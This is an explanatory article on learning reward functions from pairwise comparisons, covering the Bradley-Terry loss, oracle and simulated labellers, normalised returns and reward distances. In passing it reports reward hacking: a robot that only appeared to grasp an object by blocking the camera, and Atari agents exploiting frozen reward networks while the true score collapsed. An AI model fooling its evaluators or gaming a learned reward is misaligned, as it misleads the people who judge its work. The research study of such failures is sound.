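# Testing reward learning from pairwise preferences: oracle labels, human labels, preference budgets and label noise

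## How a reward function is learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a physics simulation. At each time step it receives an observation and chooses an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then gives it a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

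In reinforcement learning, someone has to write the function that computes the reward. In an Atari game, the score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where it is unclear what function to write. The function has to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

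One way round this is to infer the reward from an expert's demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires someone who can perform the task, and few people can control a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Most people can still recognise when such a robot is doing well, but they can't watch all of its practice, because deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses large neural networks) may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind therefore collected human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, fitted a reward function to them, and used it to rate the rest.

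The experiments used comparisons instead of scores because people were much more consistent at comparing two clips than at giving absolute scores, especially on the robotics tasks.

### The training loop

The method keeps two neural networks. One is the policy. The other, the reward network, takes in what the agent observed and did at a given step and puts out a number, the learned reward. Three processes run side by side:

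1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximise the learned reward.
2. The system draws pairs of segments, short stretches of the agent's recent behaviour, and sends them to a labeller, who compares them.
3. The reward network trains on all the answers collected so far, and the updated reward goes back to the policy.

In the 2017 experiments, a segment was a video clip of one to two seconds. A screenshot in *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) shows the labeller's four buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, can't tell. The hired labellers knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. The second rule matters because the two clips usually start from different situations, and an agent gets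 no credit for having more lives left or being on a later level of the game.

Comparisons have to be collected throughout training because a better policy reaches situations that no earlier clip showed, where the reward network's predictions are unreliable. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it knocked the ball back and forth endlessly.

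### From answers to a reward

A comparison is a judgement on two whole segments, while the policy needs a reward at every step. The link between them is a sum. Write R(A) for the learned return of segment A, the total of the reward network's outputs over A's steps. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two such totals into a predicted preference:

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

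The prediction depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is 0.5 when they are equal and moves towards 1 as A's return rises above the other. Christiano and colleagues compared this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players gives the odds of one beating the other. In practice, they also adjusted the formula to include an assumed 10% chance that the labeller answers at random.

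The database stores each answer as the two segments plus a pair of weights, μ(A) and μ(B), that add up to one. A preference for A becomes (1, 0), a preference for B becomes (0, 1), and a tie becomes (0.5, 0.5). Segment pairs answered "can't tell" never enter the database. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) kept the same scheme in their follow-up experiments, reported in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*.

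Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A over B) + μ(B) ln P(B over A)]

Suppose the reward network currently gives segment A a return of 3 and segment B a return of 1. The gap is 2, so the predicted chance that the labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. What happens next depends on the answer:

| Labeller's answer | Stored as | Loss | Effect of a training step on the gap |
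|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | (1, 0) | 0.13 | widens it slightly |
| B is better | (0, 1) | 2.13 | narrows it strongly |
| Tie | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.13 | narrows it moderately |
| Can't tell | not stored | none | none |

The size of the loss gradient with respect to the reward gap equals the difference between the predicted probability and the label. If the network predicts a preference with probability 0.88, the gradient is 0.12 when the label agrees and 0.88 when it disagrees, so an unexpected label has about seven times the effect of an expected one. This helps correct the network when it is wrong, but it also means that a mistaken label on an easy comparison can do disproportionate harm.

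The network must learn from many comparisons which moments in a clip earned the preference, because the labels don't identify them. If hitting the ball appears often in preferred segments and rarely in rejected ones, the easiest way to lower the total loss is to give the steps around a hit a higher reward.

### Why the learned reward has no fixed zero or scale

If the same two segments each last 25 steps, the length of the Atari clips, adding 1 to the learned reward of every possible step raises their returns to 28 and 26. The gap is still 2, so the prediction is still 0.88. Comparisons between segments of equal length therefore cannot determine whether an uneventful step has a reward of zero or ten, no matter how many are collected.

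Whether comparisons determine the scale of the reward depends on how the labeller errs. Doubling the learned reward turns 3 and 1 into 6 and 2, and raises the predicted preference from 0.88 to 0.98. The order of the segments is the same, but the model now predicts fewer mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analysed the case of unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the labeller errs as the Bradley-Terry model supposes, more often when two segments are close in value, the frequency of errors determines the size of the gap and therefore the scale. If the labeller never errs, the answers give only an order, and any positive multiple of the reward fits them equally well.

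A perfect labeller therefore conveys less about the reward than one who errs as the formula predicts. This missing information can matter when outcomes depend on chance. An agent may have to choose between a safe, middling outcome and a gamble that could end very well or very badly, and the order of the outcomes alone doesn't determine which to choose. As Skalse and colleagues acknowledged, these results describe an ideal case. Real datasets are finite, and real people are unlikely to err exactly as the formula predicts.

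Even in the ideal case, the scale of the learned reward depends on an assumption about the labeller. The general form of the model multiplies the reward gap by a rationality constant, β, which is high for a careful labeller and zero for one who chooses at random. The formula above sets β to 1. Doubling the reward and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so the comparisons can determine only the product of the two.

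When the labels contain no errors, larger rewards keep lowering the loss, so the rewards would grow without limit if left unchecked. In the worked example, doubling the reward cuts the loss on an agreeing label from 0.13 to 0.02, and doubling it again cuts the loss further. Researchers therefore restrain the network during training and rescale its output afterwards. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to an average of zero and set its standard deviation to 1 on the robotics tasks and 0.05 on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the adjustment every 100,000 agent steps because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of the rewards. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same model and loss to fit a navigation robot's reward to 350 human-labelled comparisons, and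 adds a penalty on large rewards and on abrupt changes between neighbouring steps.

### Evaluation with and without a known reward

Because of this freedom, comparing the individual values of a learned reward with those of a reference reward makes little sense. Researchers usually test a learned reward by training an agent on it and examining the agent's behavior. Christiano and colleagues defined two ways to evaluate that behavior.

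The quantitative evaluation applies when a known reward function generates the preferences, so that the labeller always prefers the segment with the higher total reward under that function. A good agent should then collect a high return under the same function, ideally almost as high as if it had trained on that function directly. Because the result is a number, algorithms are easy to compare.

The qualitative evaluation covers tasks that have no reward function. The researchers state a goal in ordinary language, a person compares clips by how well they fulfil it, and the researchers present video of the trained agent as evidence of success. Their best-known case is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. After 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, it could flip, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017),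 the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during that time. Members of the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplies backward rotation by a weighted mix of height, backward movement and joint activity. This reward also produced a backflip, but they judged it a lot less elegant than the one trained from comparisons.

The backflip is good evidence that the method can teach something nobody had coded, but it is a weak way to measure performance. The researchers labelled the clips and judged the result themselves, and a video can't show whether a change to the algorithm made learning 10% faster. Each run also needs new labels because the clips come from the agent being trained, so testing ten variants of the algorithm with five runs each could take close to fifty hours of labelling for the backflip alone.

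Labellers can also be fooled. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A reward computed from the object's actual position would have detected this. The team had to add thick white lines to the scene to help the labellers judge depth.

The method is meant for tasks whose reward nobody can write down, but progress can be measured easily and precisely only on tasks that already have a reward function. Researchers therefore mostly test it on tasks with a coded reward, which they hide from the agent and use at the end to measure its performance. The hidden reward also lets them replace the human labeller with an oracle, a program that reads this reward and always prefers the segment with the higher return. An oracle answers instantly and for free. Ibarz and colleagues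 chose Atari partly because its "true" rewards allow objective scoring and fast experiments with an oracle, and most of their runs did not use a human labeller.

The score is meaningful only to the extent that people want the behavior that earns the hidden reward. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose a different goal in the racing game Enduro, where points come from overtaking. They used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to stay level with the other cars, and it did so for a substantial part of each episode. The agent would appear to have failed if it were judged by the game's points.

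### Earlier work with simulated preferences

Researchers were using hidden rewards and simulated labellers well before 2017. In 2012, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, used an automated expert to compare pairs of short trajectories. The expert chose the trajectory closer to what a hand-designed target policy would have done, with some chance of error when the two were hard to distinguish. The learner had no access to the reward, which was used only for scoring on four small control problems, including balancing a bicycle.

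Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, ranked each new whole trajectory against the best so far. They emulated the expert "for the sake of reproducibility". In a simulated cancer treatment, the emulated expert favoured the course that ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. *APRIL* needed about 15 rankings to catch up with a method that had started from an expert demonstration. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, gave the simulated user an adjustable level of competence. In a small grid world, the user made more mistakes when the learner underestimated that competence, because the learner improved more slowly and kept offering pairs that were hard to tell apart.

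Christiano and colleagues applied the same basic approach to larger problems. Earlier learners relied on a handful of dimensions or on hand-coded features, whereas the 2017 reward networks handled robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and raw Atari images. The team also used labels from real people, and remarked that it was unclear whether the method of Wilson and colleagues could work with human feedback.

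That doubt also applies to newer work. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reliance on an oracle as a limiting assumption of otherwise generally successful methods. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used only oracle labels, and the new algorithm matched or beat its rivals on most tasks. With crowd-sourced human labels, none of the algorithms predicted the answers well, and none did better with deliberately chosen comparisons than with random ones. The paper's tentative explanation is that the crowd held several conflicting preferences, which a model of a single labeller cannot represent.

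## Hiding the true reward and scoring against it

Hiding the coded reward makes the test fair only if the agent can learn about the goal from the comparisons and nothing else. Games and simulators contain other hints, because their designers built them around the reward.

### Closing the leaks

In Atari, the most obvious way the true reward can leak is through the score on the screen. The reward network receives the same images as the policy, so it could learn that labellers prefer clips in which the score goes up, and ignore the rest of the picture. The experiment would then test whether the network can read digits. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score area in all seven of their games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

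The blanking has to be exact. Ibarz and colleagues also trained their agents on recorded human play, and they found by accident that a small mismatch between the area blanked in the recordings and the area blanked in the agent's own frames cut scores to zero in the games that depended most on the recordings.

Less obviously, the end of an episode can leak information about the true reward. In the standard robotics tasks, the episode stops when the robot falls over. Suppose the learned reward is about +1 at every step, whatever the robot does. A robot that falls after 50 steps collects about 50, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects about 1,000, so the agent learns to balance without any comparisons. If the reward were −1 per step, the agent would learn to fall at once. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward, so which behavior the agent learns would be partly accidental.

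Atari has the same problem, since the usual set-up treats both a lost life and the end of the game as the end of an episode. The learning algorithm counts no reward after an episode ends, which marks dying as bad whenever rewards are positive. Christiano and colleagues withheld these end-of-episode signals, so the agent experienced one continuous episode even though the game still restarted in the background.

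Without these signals, the hidden reward had to account for falls and deaths in another way, so Christiano and colleagues replaced the early endings in the robotics tasks with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions. In every Atari game except Pong, they made the oracle subtract a penalty when a game ended. The agent never receives these penalties directly, so it has to learn them from comparisons in which the oracle prefers the clip without the fall or death.

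This repair can change the task. In Seaquest the player steers a submarine that must surface for air, and Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to surface. The penalty for ending a game was small, and an agent that stayed down had more time to shoot enemies. The comparisons also did not show how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting. The agents scored about 500 points, while the same algorithm trained on the true reward scored 12,400.

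### Why the torque penalties went

Christiano and colleagues removed one penalty from the robotics rewards for a different reason. The standard rewards subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. An oracle can read these forces exactly, but a person watching a video can't see them. With the penalty in place, the oracle would sometimes prefer a clip for a reason no viewer could see, and the final evaluation would lower the scores of human-trained agents for something their labellers couldn't judge. The team concluded that such rewards represent human preferences poorly. Because of the change, returns on the altered tasks are not directly comparable with published results on the originals.

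### Reference runs and normalised return

A true return of 3,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how high a return the task allows. Researchers therefore train a reference agent directly on the true reward, ideally with everything else unchanged. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave their reference agents the same preliminary phase of free exploration as the preference-trained agents. Otherwise the comparison would have mixed the effect of the exploration with that of the labels.

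The reference agent still has one large advantage, because it receives a reward at every step. In their fullest schedule, Ibarz and colleagues used 6,800 comparisons of two 25-step clips each, covering at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps. They noted that an agent that saw the true reward on only 1% of its steps would perform very poorly.

Dividing one agent's return by the other's gives the normalised return. *B-Pref* defines it as

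normalised return = average true return of the preference-trained agent / average true return of the reference agent

and its main results apply this once training has converged. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, instead divide at each point of training and average the ratios:

normalised return = (1/T) × Σₜ (true reward of the preference-trained agent at t / true reward of the reference agent at t)

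Here T is the number of training steps. The two definitions can disagree about which run is better. Take two invented runs, measured three times:

| | Early | Middle | End | End ratio | Average of the three ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference agent | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | | |
| Run A | 150 | 400 | 700 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Run B | 50 | 400 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

Run B ends far ahead, but run A has the better average because of a 100-point lead early on, when every agent still scored poorly. The averaged ratio rewards fast learning, which matters if training is expensive, but a small denominator early in training can dominate it. The end ratio doesn't measure learning speed.

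Both versions also need returns that are positive and measured from a sensible zero. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards in a maze task where all returns were negative. The agent trained on the true reward got −5.19, and one trained on a reward learned from comparisons got −5.57. Dividing the second return by the first gives 1.07, which looks like an improvement although the second agent did worse. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this problem in their summary across games by setting 0 at the return of a random policy and 1 at the best return in any of their own set-ups. A score of 1 on that scale, however, doesn't mean that an agent matched one trained on the true reward.

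### How a score can exceed 1

A score can exceed 1 because the denominator is the return that a particular algorithm reached, which can be well below the highest possible return. Metcalf and colleagues treat the reference agent as an upper bound, but one of their own scores was 1.01 after a single round of human comparisons and 20,000 further training steps.

A learned reward can also be easier to learn from than the true one. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, robots trained on a reward learned from 1,400 oracle comparisons did slightly better on average than robots trained on the true reward. The team tentatively suggests that the reward network gives positive values to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the agent receives reward earlier.

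A weak or erratic reference has the same effect on the ratio. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, and Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, both trained agents on recorded behaviour from D4RL, a benchmark that scores a random policy at 0 and an expert at 100. Both used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of Hopper data, a mixture of medium and expert performance. The reference agents averaged 80.8 (standard deviation 44.5) in the first paper and 104.5 (standard deviation 4.5) in the second. An agent that scores 100 on this task would therefore have a normalised return of 1.24 against the first reference and 0.96 against the second. For this reason, a report that gives such a ratio should also give the reference agent's raw score.

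### Success rates, averages and seeds

For robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button, Lee and colleagues replaced the return with the success rate, the share of attempts that meet a criterion set by the task's designers. The success rate gives no credit to an agent that earns a good return by hovering near the button, but it also treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. An agent trained on preferences can still beat the reference agent, because the reference agent is trained to maximise the coded reward rather than the success rate. On a task that required opening a door, Luu and colleagues' method succeeded 84.0% of the time with ten oracle-labelled pairs and many automatically labelled ones, compared with 79.2% for training on the true reward. The standard deviations were 8.4 and 5.9 points over five runs, so the lead is weak evidence of a real advantage.

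Success rates also work on physical robots, where no coded reward is available, but the samples tend to be small. Luu and colleagues' robot lifted a banana in 80% of attempts, compared with 50% for a simpler method, a difference of three attempts out of ten.

Reinforcement learning results vary a great deal from run to run, even when the only change is the seed for the random number generator. Lee and colleagues therefore reported the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. One lucky run can't raise this average, but the average also may not show that a method collapses in two runs out of ten, which a user of a learned reward would want to know.

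| Work | Main score | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | True return | 5 in robotics, 3 in Atari, 1 with human labels |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Game score | 3, or 1 with human labels |
| Lee and colleagues | Normalised return at convergence or success rate | 10 |
| Metcalf and colleagues | Normalised return averaged over training | 10 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | D4RL score | 8 |
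| Luu and colleagues | D4RL score or success rate | 5 |

The human-labelled results in the early experiments are the weakest entries because each comes from a single run, which isn't enough to tell how much of the result was luck.

### Plotting the learned reward against the true one

All of these scores measure the agent's behaviour, which tests the learned reward only indirectly. Ibarz and colleagues pointed out that, with oracle labels, a poor score can mean either that the reward network failed to fit the answers or that the agent failed to maximise a good reward. A good score can also hide errors in the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and scores well, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred outcome.

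The simplest direct check is a scatter plot. After a successful run, Ibarz and colleagues froze the policy and the reward network, cut the agent's play into sequences, and plotted each sequence's learned reward against the points the game awarded. A perfect reward would put the dots on a rising straight line. The line's slope and position don't matter, because the scale and zero of a learned reward are arbitrary.

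They did this for sequences of 25 steps, the length of a training clip, and of 1,000 steps. For rewards learned from oracle labels, the dots lay reasonably close to a line in most games, and closer over 1,000 steps than over 25. Rewards learned from human labels lined up less well in several games. If the network gives a reward a second too early, the error is large over 25 steps but almost vanishes over 1,000. An agent may still be able to exploit the bad timing by collecting the early reward and never finishing the task.

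The plots also showed a limit of comparisons. Comparing a 10-point clip with an 11-point clip produces the same label as comparing it with a 100-point clip, so the network can learn the sizes of rewards only if its training data includes suitable pairs in between.

In Enduro, judging the network by how well it predicts the labels would understate how well it learned the true reward. Its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value, yet its reward tracked the game score closely. Enduro awards points continuously, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a single point, and the oracle still prefers the higher-scoring one. The network missed many of these tiny differences but detected important events, such as crashes.

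Correlation summarizes a scatter plot as a single number from −1 to 1. Rajaram and colleagues calculated the correlation between learned and true rewards step by step over whole datasets and found that it does not always predict how well the agent performs. On one set of simulated kitchen tasks, with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed, the reward learned by Preference Transformer, an existing method, had a correlation of −0.26 with the true reward. Agents trained on it scored 53.4, almost the same as the 54.0 of agents trained on the true reward.

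Such a result has at least two possible explanations. The agents learned from recorded behaviour, and an algorithm that stays close to good recordings may do well even with a bad reward. Alternatively, step-by-step correlation may penalise differences that don't affect what the agent should do.

### Distances between reward functions

Potential shaping is a difference of this harmless kind. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is higher nearer the goal, a step toward the goal gets a bonus and a step away gets a penalty of about the same size. The terms in the middle of an episode cancel, so the best policy stays the same even though the individual rewards can look completely different.

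Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to ignore shaping and scale. It takes two steps. The first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action, with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from every reward for leaving s, and therefore also from the average reward for leaving s, so taking that average away cancels it. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

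EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposed ones, and 0.22 when the correlation is 0.9. If both rewards depend only on the state reached, the conversion subtracts a constant, so the distance can be computed from the ordinary correlation between the rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare rewards computed by an image-and-text model with true rewards for reaching a goal.

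Gleave and colleagues also tested the correlation between whole-episode returns, which plots like those of Ibarz and colleagues show. When episodes start from different states, shaping adds a different amount to each return. In a simple control task, two equivalent rewards were 0.56 apart on this measure and less than 0.001 apart under EPIC.

In the maze task, they measured several rewards against the true one, using moves made by a random policy, by an expert, or by a mixture of the two. They then trained new agents on each reward:

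| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from oracle comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, from states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the measure | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distance predicts the return well for the two learned rewards, but it can mislead for Mirage. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and expert moves almost never do, so on either set of moves Mirage seemed closer to the true reward than the reward learned from comparisons did, yet an agent trained on Mirage failed badly. Only the mixture of random and expert moves exposed the problem. Gleave and colleagues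 proved that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the guarantee weakens as the coverage distribution misses more of the moves that the best policies make.

EPIC also counts moves that the environment doesn't allow. A successor called DARD (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) uses the environment's actual dynamics, but came without a guarantee about lost return. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of distances with such a guarantee. These also treat two rewards as equal if they differ only in how they divide the same expected reward among the possible next states. The STARC distances give both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and they cover all pairs of policies, while EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal ones. However, they apply to one environment at a time and require its dynamics, and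 the proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions. A worst-case limit also doesn't show whether a particular algorithm will find the bad policy.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward

In the maze experiment, the policies that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trained alongside its rewards did well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were adequate for the situations the original policies visited but wrong elsewhere, where an untrained agent spends much of its time.

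Ibarz and colleagues had seen something similar in Atari. They took the reward network from their best run in each game, froze it so that no new labels could change it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. Although the reward was finished from the start, the new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the nine games, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward climbed during training while the game score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that the network rewarded too highly and repeated it at the expense of the score.

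These networks came from successful runs and had received labels throughout training, so collecting all the comparisons at the beginning didn't cause the failure. The scatter plot for Montezuma's Revenge had shown good agreement between the game score and a reward learned from oracle labels, but it included only play by an agent whose bad habits the labeller had been able to correct. When labelling continues, a new exploit soon appears in the clips, the labeller ranks those clips lower, and the network learns to stop rewarding the exploit. Ibarz and colleagues still saw predicted reward temporarily rise while the score fell under continued labelling, especially with noisy labels, but the problem persisted only when the reward was frozen.

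The published curves show only one run per game, so we can't tell from them how often such a collapse happens, but they do show why the hidden reward is useful. Without the game score, the only curve to plot would have been the predicted reward, which was rising, though a person watching the agents might still have noticed that something was wrong.

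## Simulated labellers that answer from the true reward

An oracle answers using only the true return of each segment, without watching the clips. In 2024, Metcalf and colleagues described it as the most commonly used labeller in this research. Researchers also use language models as labellers, but those can label segments without using the true reward.

### Why the oracle became the default

Researchers use simulated labellers mainly because human labelling takes so long. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that a person labels 750 comparisons an hour, so their largest budget of 6,800 labels would take about nine hours for a single run. With the oracle, they tested three main set-ups on nine games, with four label budgets and three runs for each combination. Those 324 runs used just over a million labels, which would have taken a person about 1,400 hours.

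An oracle also makes failures easier to trace. Its labels always match the true reward, so a failure must come from the reward network or the agent. With human labels, a failure may also occur because the labeller makes mistakes or wants something other than what the game rewards. To separate these two causes, Ibarz and colleagues also ran simulated labellers that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Their other answers still followed the game's reward, so the team could attribute a loss of score to the mistakes alone.

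### Ties and near-ties

When two segments earn exactly the same return, the oracle of Christiano and colleagues reports a tie. The formula that Lee and colleagues give for a perfect labeller instead returns (1, 0) if the first segment earned more and (0, 1) otherwise, so the second segment wins every tie. If the two segments come in random order, each is equally likely to win. The labels for tied pairs still average 0.5, but the network needs many such pairs before the random labels cancel out.

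Ties are common in games with sparse rewards, where many short clips contain no points. In Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, a high proportion of Ibarz and colleagues' pairs consisted of two such clips. Christiano and colleagues considered such ties informative as long as they were not too common. If most pairs are ties, few labels show what earns points, and Ibarz and colleagues gave this as one reason sparse rewards are harder to learn.

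Ties also affect how to read the training loss. Even a network that predicts a tie perfectly has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, on that comparison. If half the pairs are ties, the average loss can't fall below about 0.35.

Dense rewards cause the opposite problem. Many robotics tasks give a fractional reward at every step, so two clips almost never have exactly equal returns, and the oracle nearly always labels one as better, however small the difference. In Enduro, for example, a single point can separate two clips that look the same.

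People struggle to judge pairs with similar true returns. In the experiments for *CLARIFY* (2025), a method that selects clearer comparisons, people judged pairs whose true returns differed by 1, 10 or 30 in a walking task and by 10, 100 or 300 in two robot-arm tasks. As the difference grew, people found more of the pairs clear and answered more accurately, whereas an oracle is 100% accurate at all of these differences.

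### The B-Pref labeller step by step

Lee and colleagues wrote a single program for their benchmark that can imitate several kinds of human error. Given segments A and B, it works as follows:

1. **Skip.** If the higher of the two returns is below a skip threshold, δ_skip, the program discards the pair. This imitates a person who sees nothing worth rewarding in either clip.
2. **Tie.** If the two returns differ by less than a tie threshold, δ_equal, the program answers (0.5, 0.5).
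3. **Choice.** Otherwise, it draws a preference at random from the Bradley-Terry model.
4. **Flip.** With probability ε, it reverses that preference, as a person might by pressing the wrong button.

The probability in the third step is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [D(A) − D(B)]))

where D is a discounted return:

D(A) = Σₜ γ^(H−t) × r(t)

Here r(t) is the true reward at step t of a segment with H steps, and β is the rationality constant. The last step counts in full, and each earlier step counts γ times as much as the one after it, where the discount γ is at most 1. This imitates a person who remembers the end of a clip best. With γ = 0.9 and the 50-step segments that Lee and colleagues used for walking robots, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step counts less than 1% as much as the last. Christiano and colleagues left discounting out of their formula.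 They said this could be read as assuming that the labeller doesn't care when things happen within a clip.

The skip and tie steps use undiscounted returns. Setting δ_equal to zero turns off the tie step, but setting δ_skip to zero turns off the skip step only if returns are never negative. In a task that gives a penalty at every step, the algorithm as written would discard every pair even with δ_skip at zero.

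### Thresholds that follow the agent

A fixed threshold can't serve several tasks, because a difference of 1 may be large under one reward function and trivial under another. Lee and colleagues therefore tied the thresholds to the agent's current performance:

δ = (H / T) × R_avg × 0.1

T is the number of steps in an episode and R_avg is the average true return of the current policy. The product of the first two factors is the return of an average segment, so the threshold is a tenth of that return.

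As a result, the tie threshold rises as the agent improves. Suppose two 50-step segments from 1,000-step episodes have returns of 20 and 22. When the agent averages 200 per episode, the threshold is 1 and the labeller prefers the second segment. When the agent averages 800, the threshold is 4 and the labeller marks the same pair as a tie.

### One pair, six labellers

The benchmark uses this program to create six labellers. Oracle has infinite β, γ = 1, ε = 0 and both thresholds at zero. Each of the others changes one of these settings, so researchers can study one kind of error at a time.

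To see where their answers diverge, take an invented pair of five-step segments:

- Segment A has rewards of 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and a return of 5.
- Segment B has rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 and a return of 4.

Episodes last 100 steps and the agent currently averages 1,200 per episode, so an average segment earns 60 and the adaptive threshold is 6.

| Labeller | Change from Oracle | Calculation | Answer |
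|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | 5 is more than 4 | A |
| Stoc | β = 1 | a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 | A 73% of the time, B 27% |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | 5 is more than 4, with a 10% chance of a flip | A 90% of the time, B 10% |
| Skip | adaptive skip threshold | the higher return, 5, is below 6 | pair discarded |
| Equal | adaptive tie threshold | the difference, 1, is below 6 | tie |
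| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | discounted returns are 3.28 for A and 4 for B | B |

Skip and Equal would have answered differently earlier in training. When the agent averaged 100 per episode, the threshold was 0.5 and both labellers chose A. At an average of 600, the threshold was 3, so Equal labelled the pair a tie while Skip still chose A.

The paper's main text gives ε as 0.1 for Mistake, but the appendix gives it as 0, which would make Mistake identical to Oracle. The 0 appears to be a slip, because the code that Lee and colleagues published uses 0.1.

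### Errors on close pairs and errors on all pairs

Stoc and Mistake both give wrong answers at random, but on different pairs. Stoc's error rate depends on how far apart the two returns are, whereas Mistake's is the same for every pair:

| Difference in true return | Stoc's error rate | Mistake's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 10% |

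The two error rates are equal at a difference of about 2.2. Below that, Stoc makes more errors, but the segments it confuses are nearly equal in value. Mistake sometimes prefers a robot lying on its back to one that is walking. The human answers collected for *CLARIFY* fit Stoc's pattern better, since accuracy rose with the difference in return, though people may also slip occasionally on easy pairs.

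*S-EPOA* (2024), a method that looks for pairs of clips that are easy to tell apart, uses a third kind of simulated labeller. It answers at random when the full trajectories that the two clips come from have nearly identical returns, and makes no errors otherwise. Two clearly different clips can therefore receive a random label.

Stoc's error rate also depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying every true reward by 10 leaves the task and the best policy unchanged, but a difference of 1 between two options becomes a difference of 10, and the error rate for that pair falls from 27% to almost zero. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that a Bradley-Terry labeller approaches an error-free one as the reward is scaled up.

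A labeller with β = 1 can therefore make many errors in one task and almost none in another. In the *CLARIFY* experiments, the smallest return difference was 1 in the walking task and 10 in the robot-arm tasks. With β = 1, Stoc would mislabel about 27% of pairs with a difference of 1 and about one in 22,000 with a difference of 10, although people found the smallest differences hard to judge in both kinds of task.

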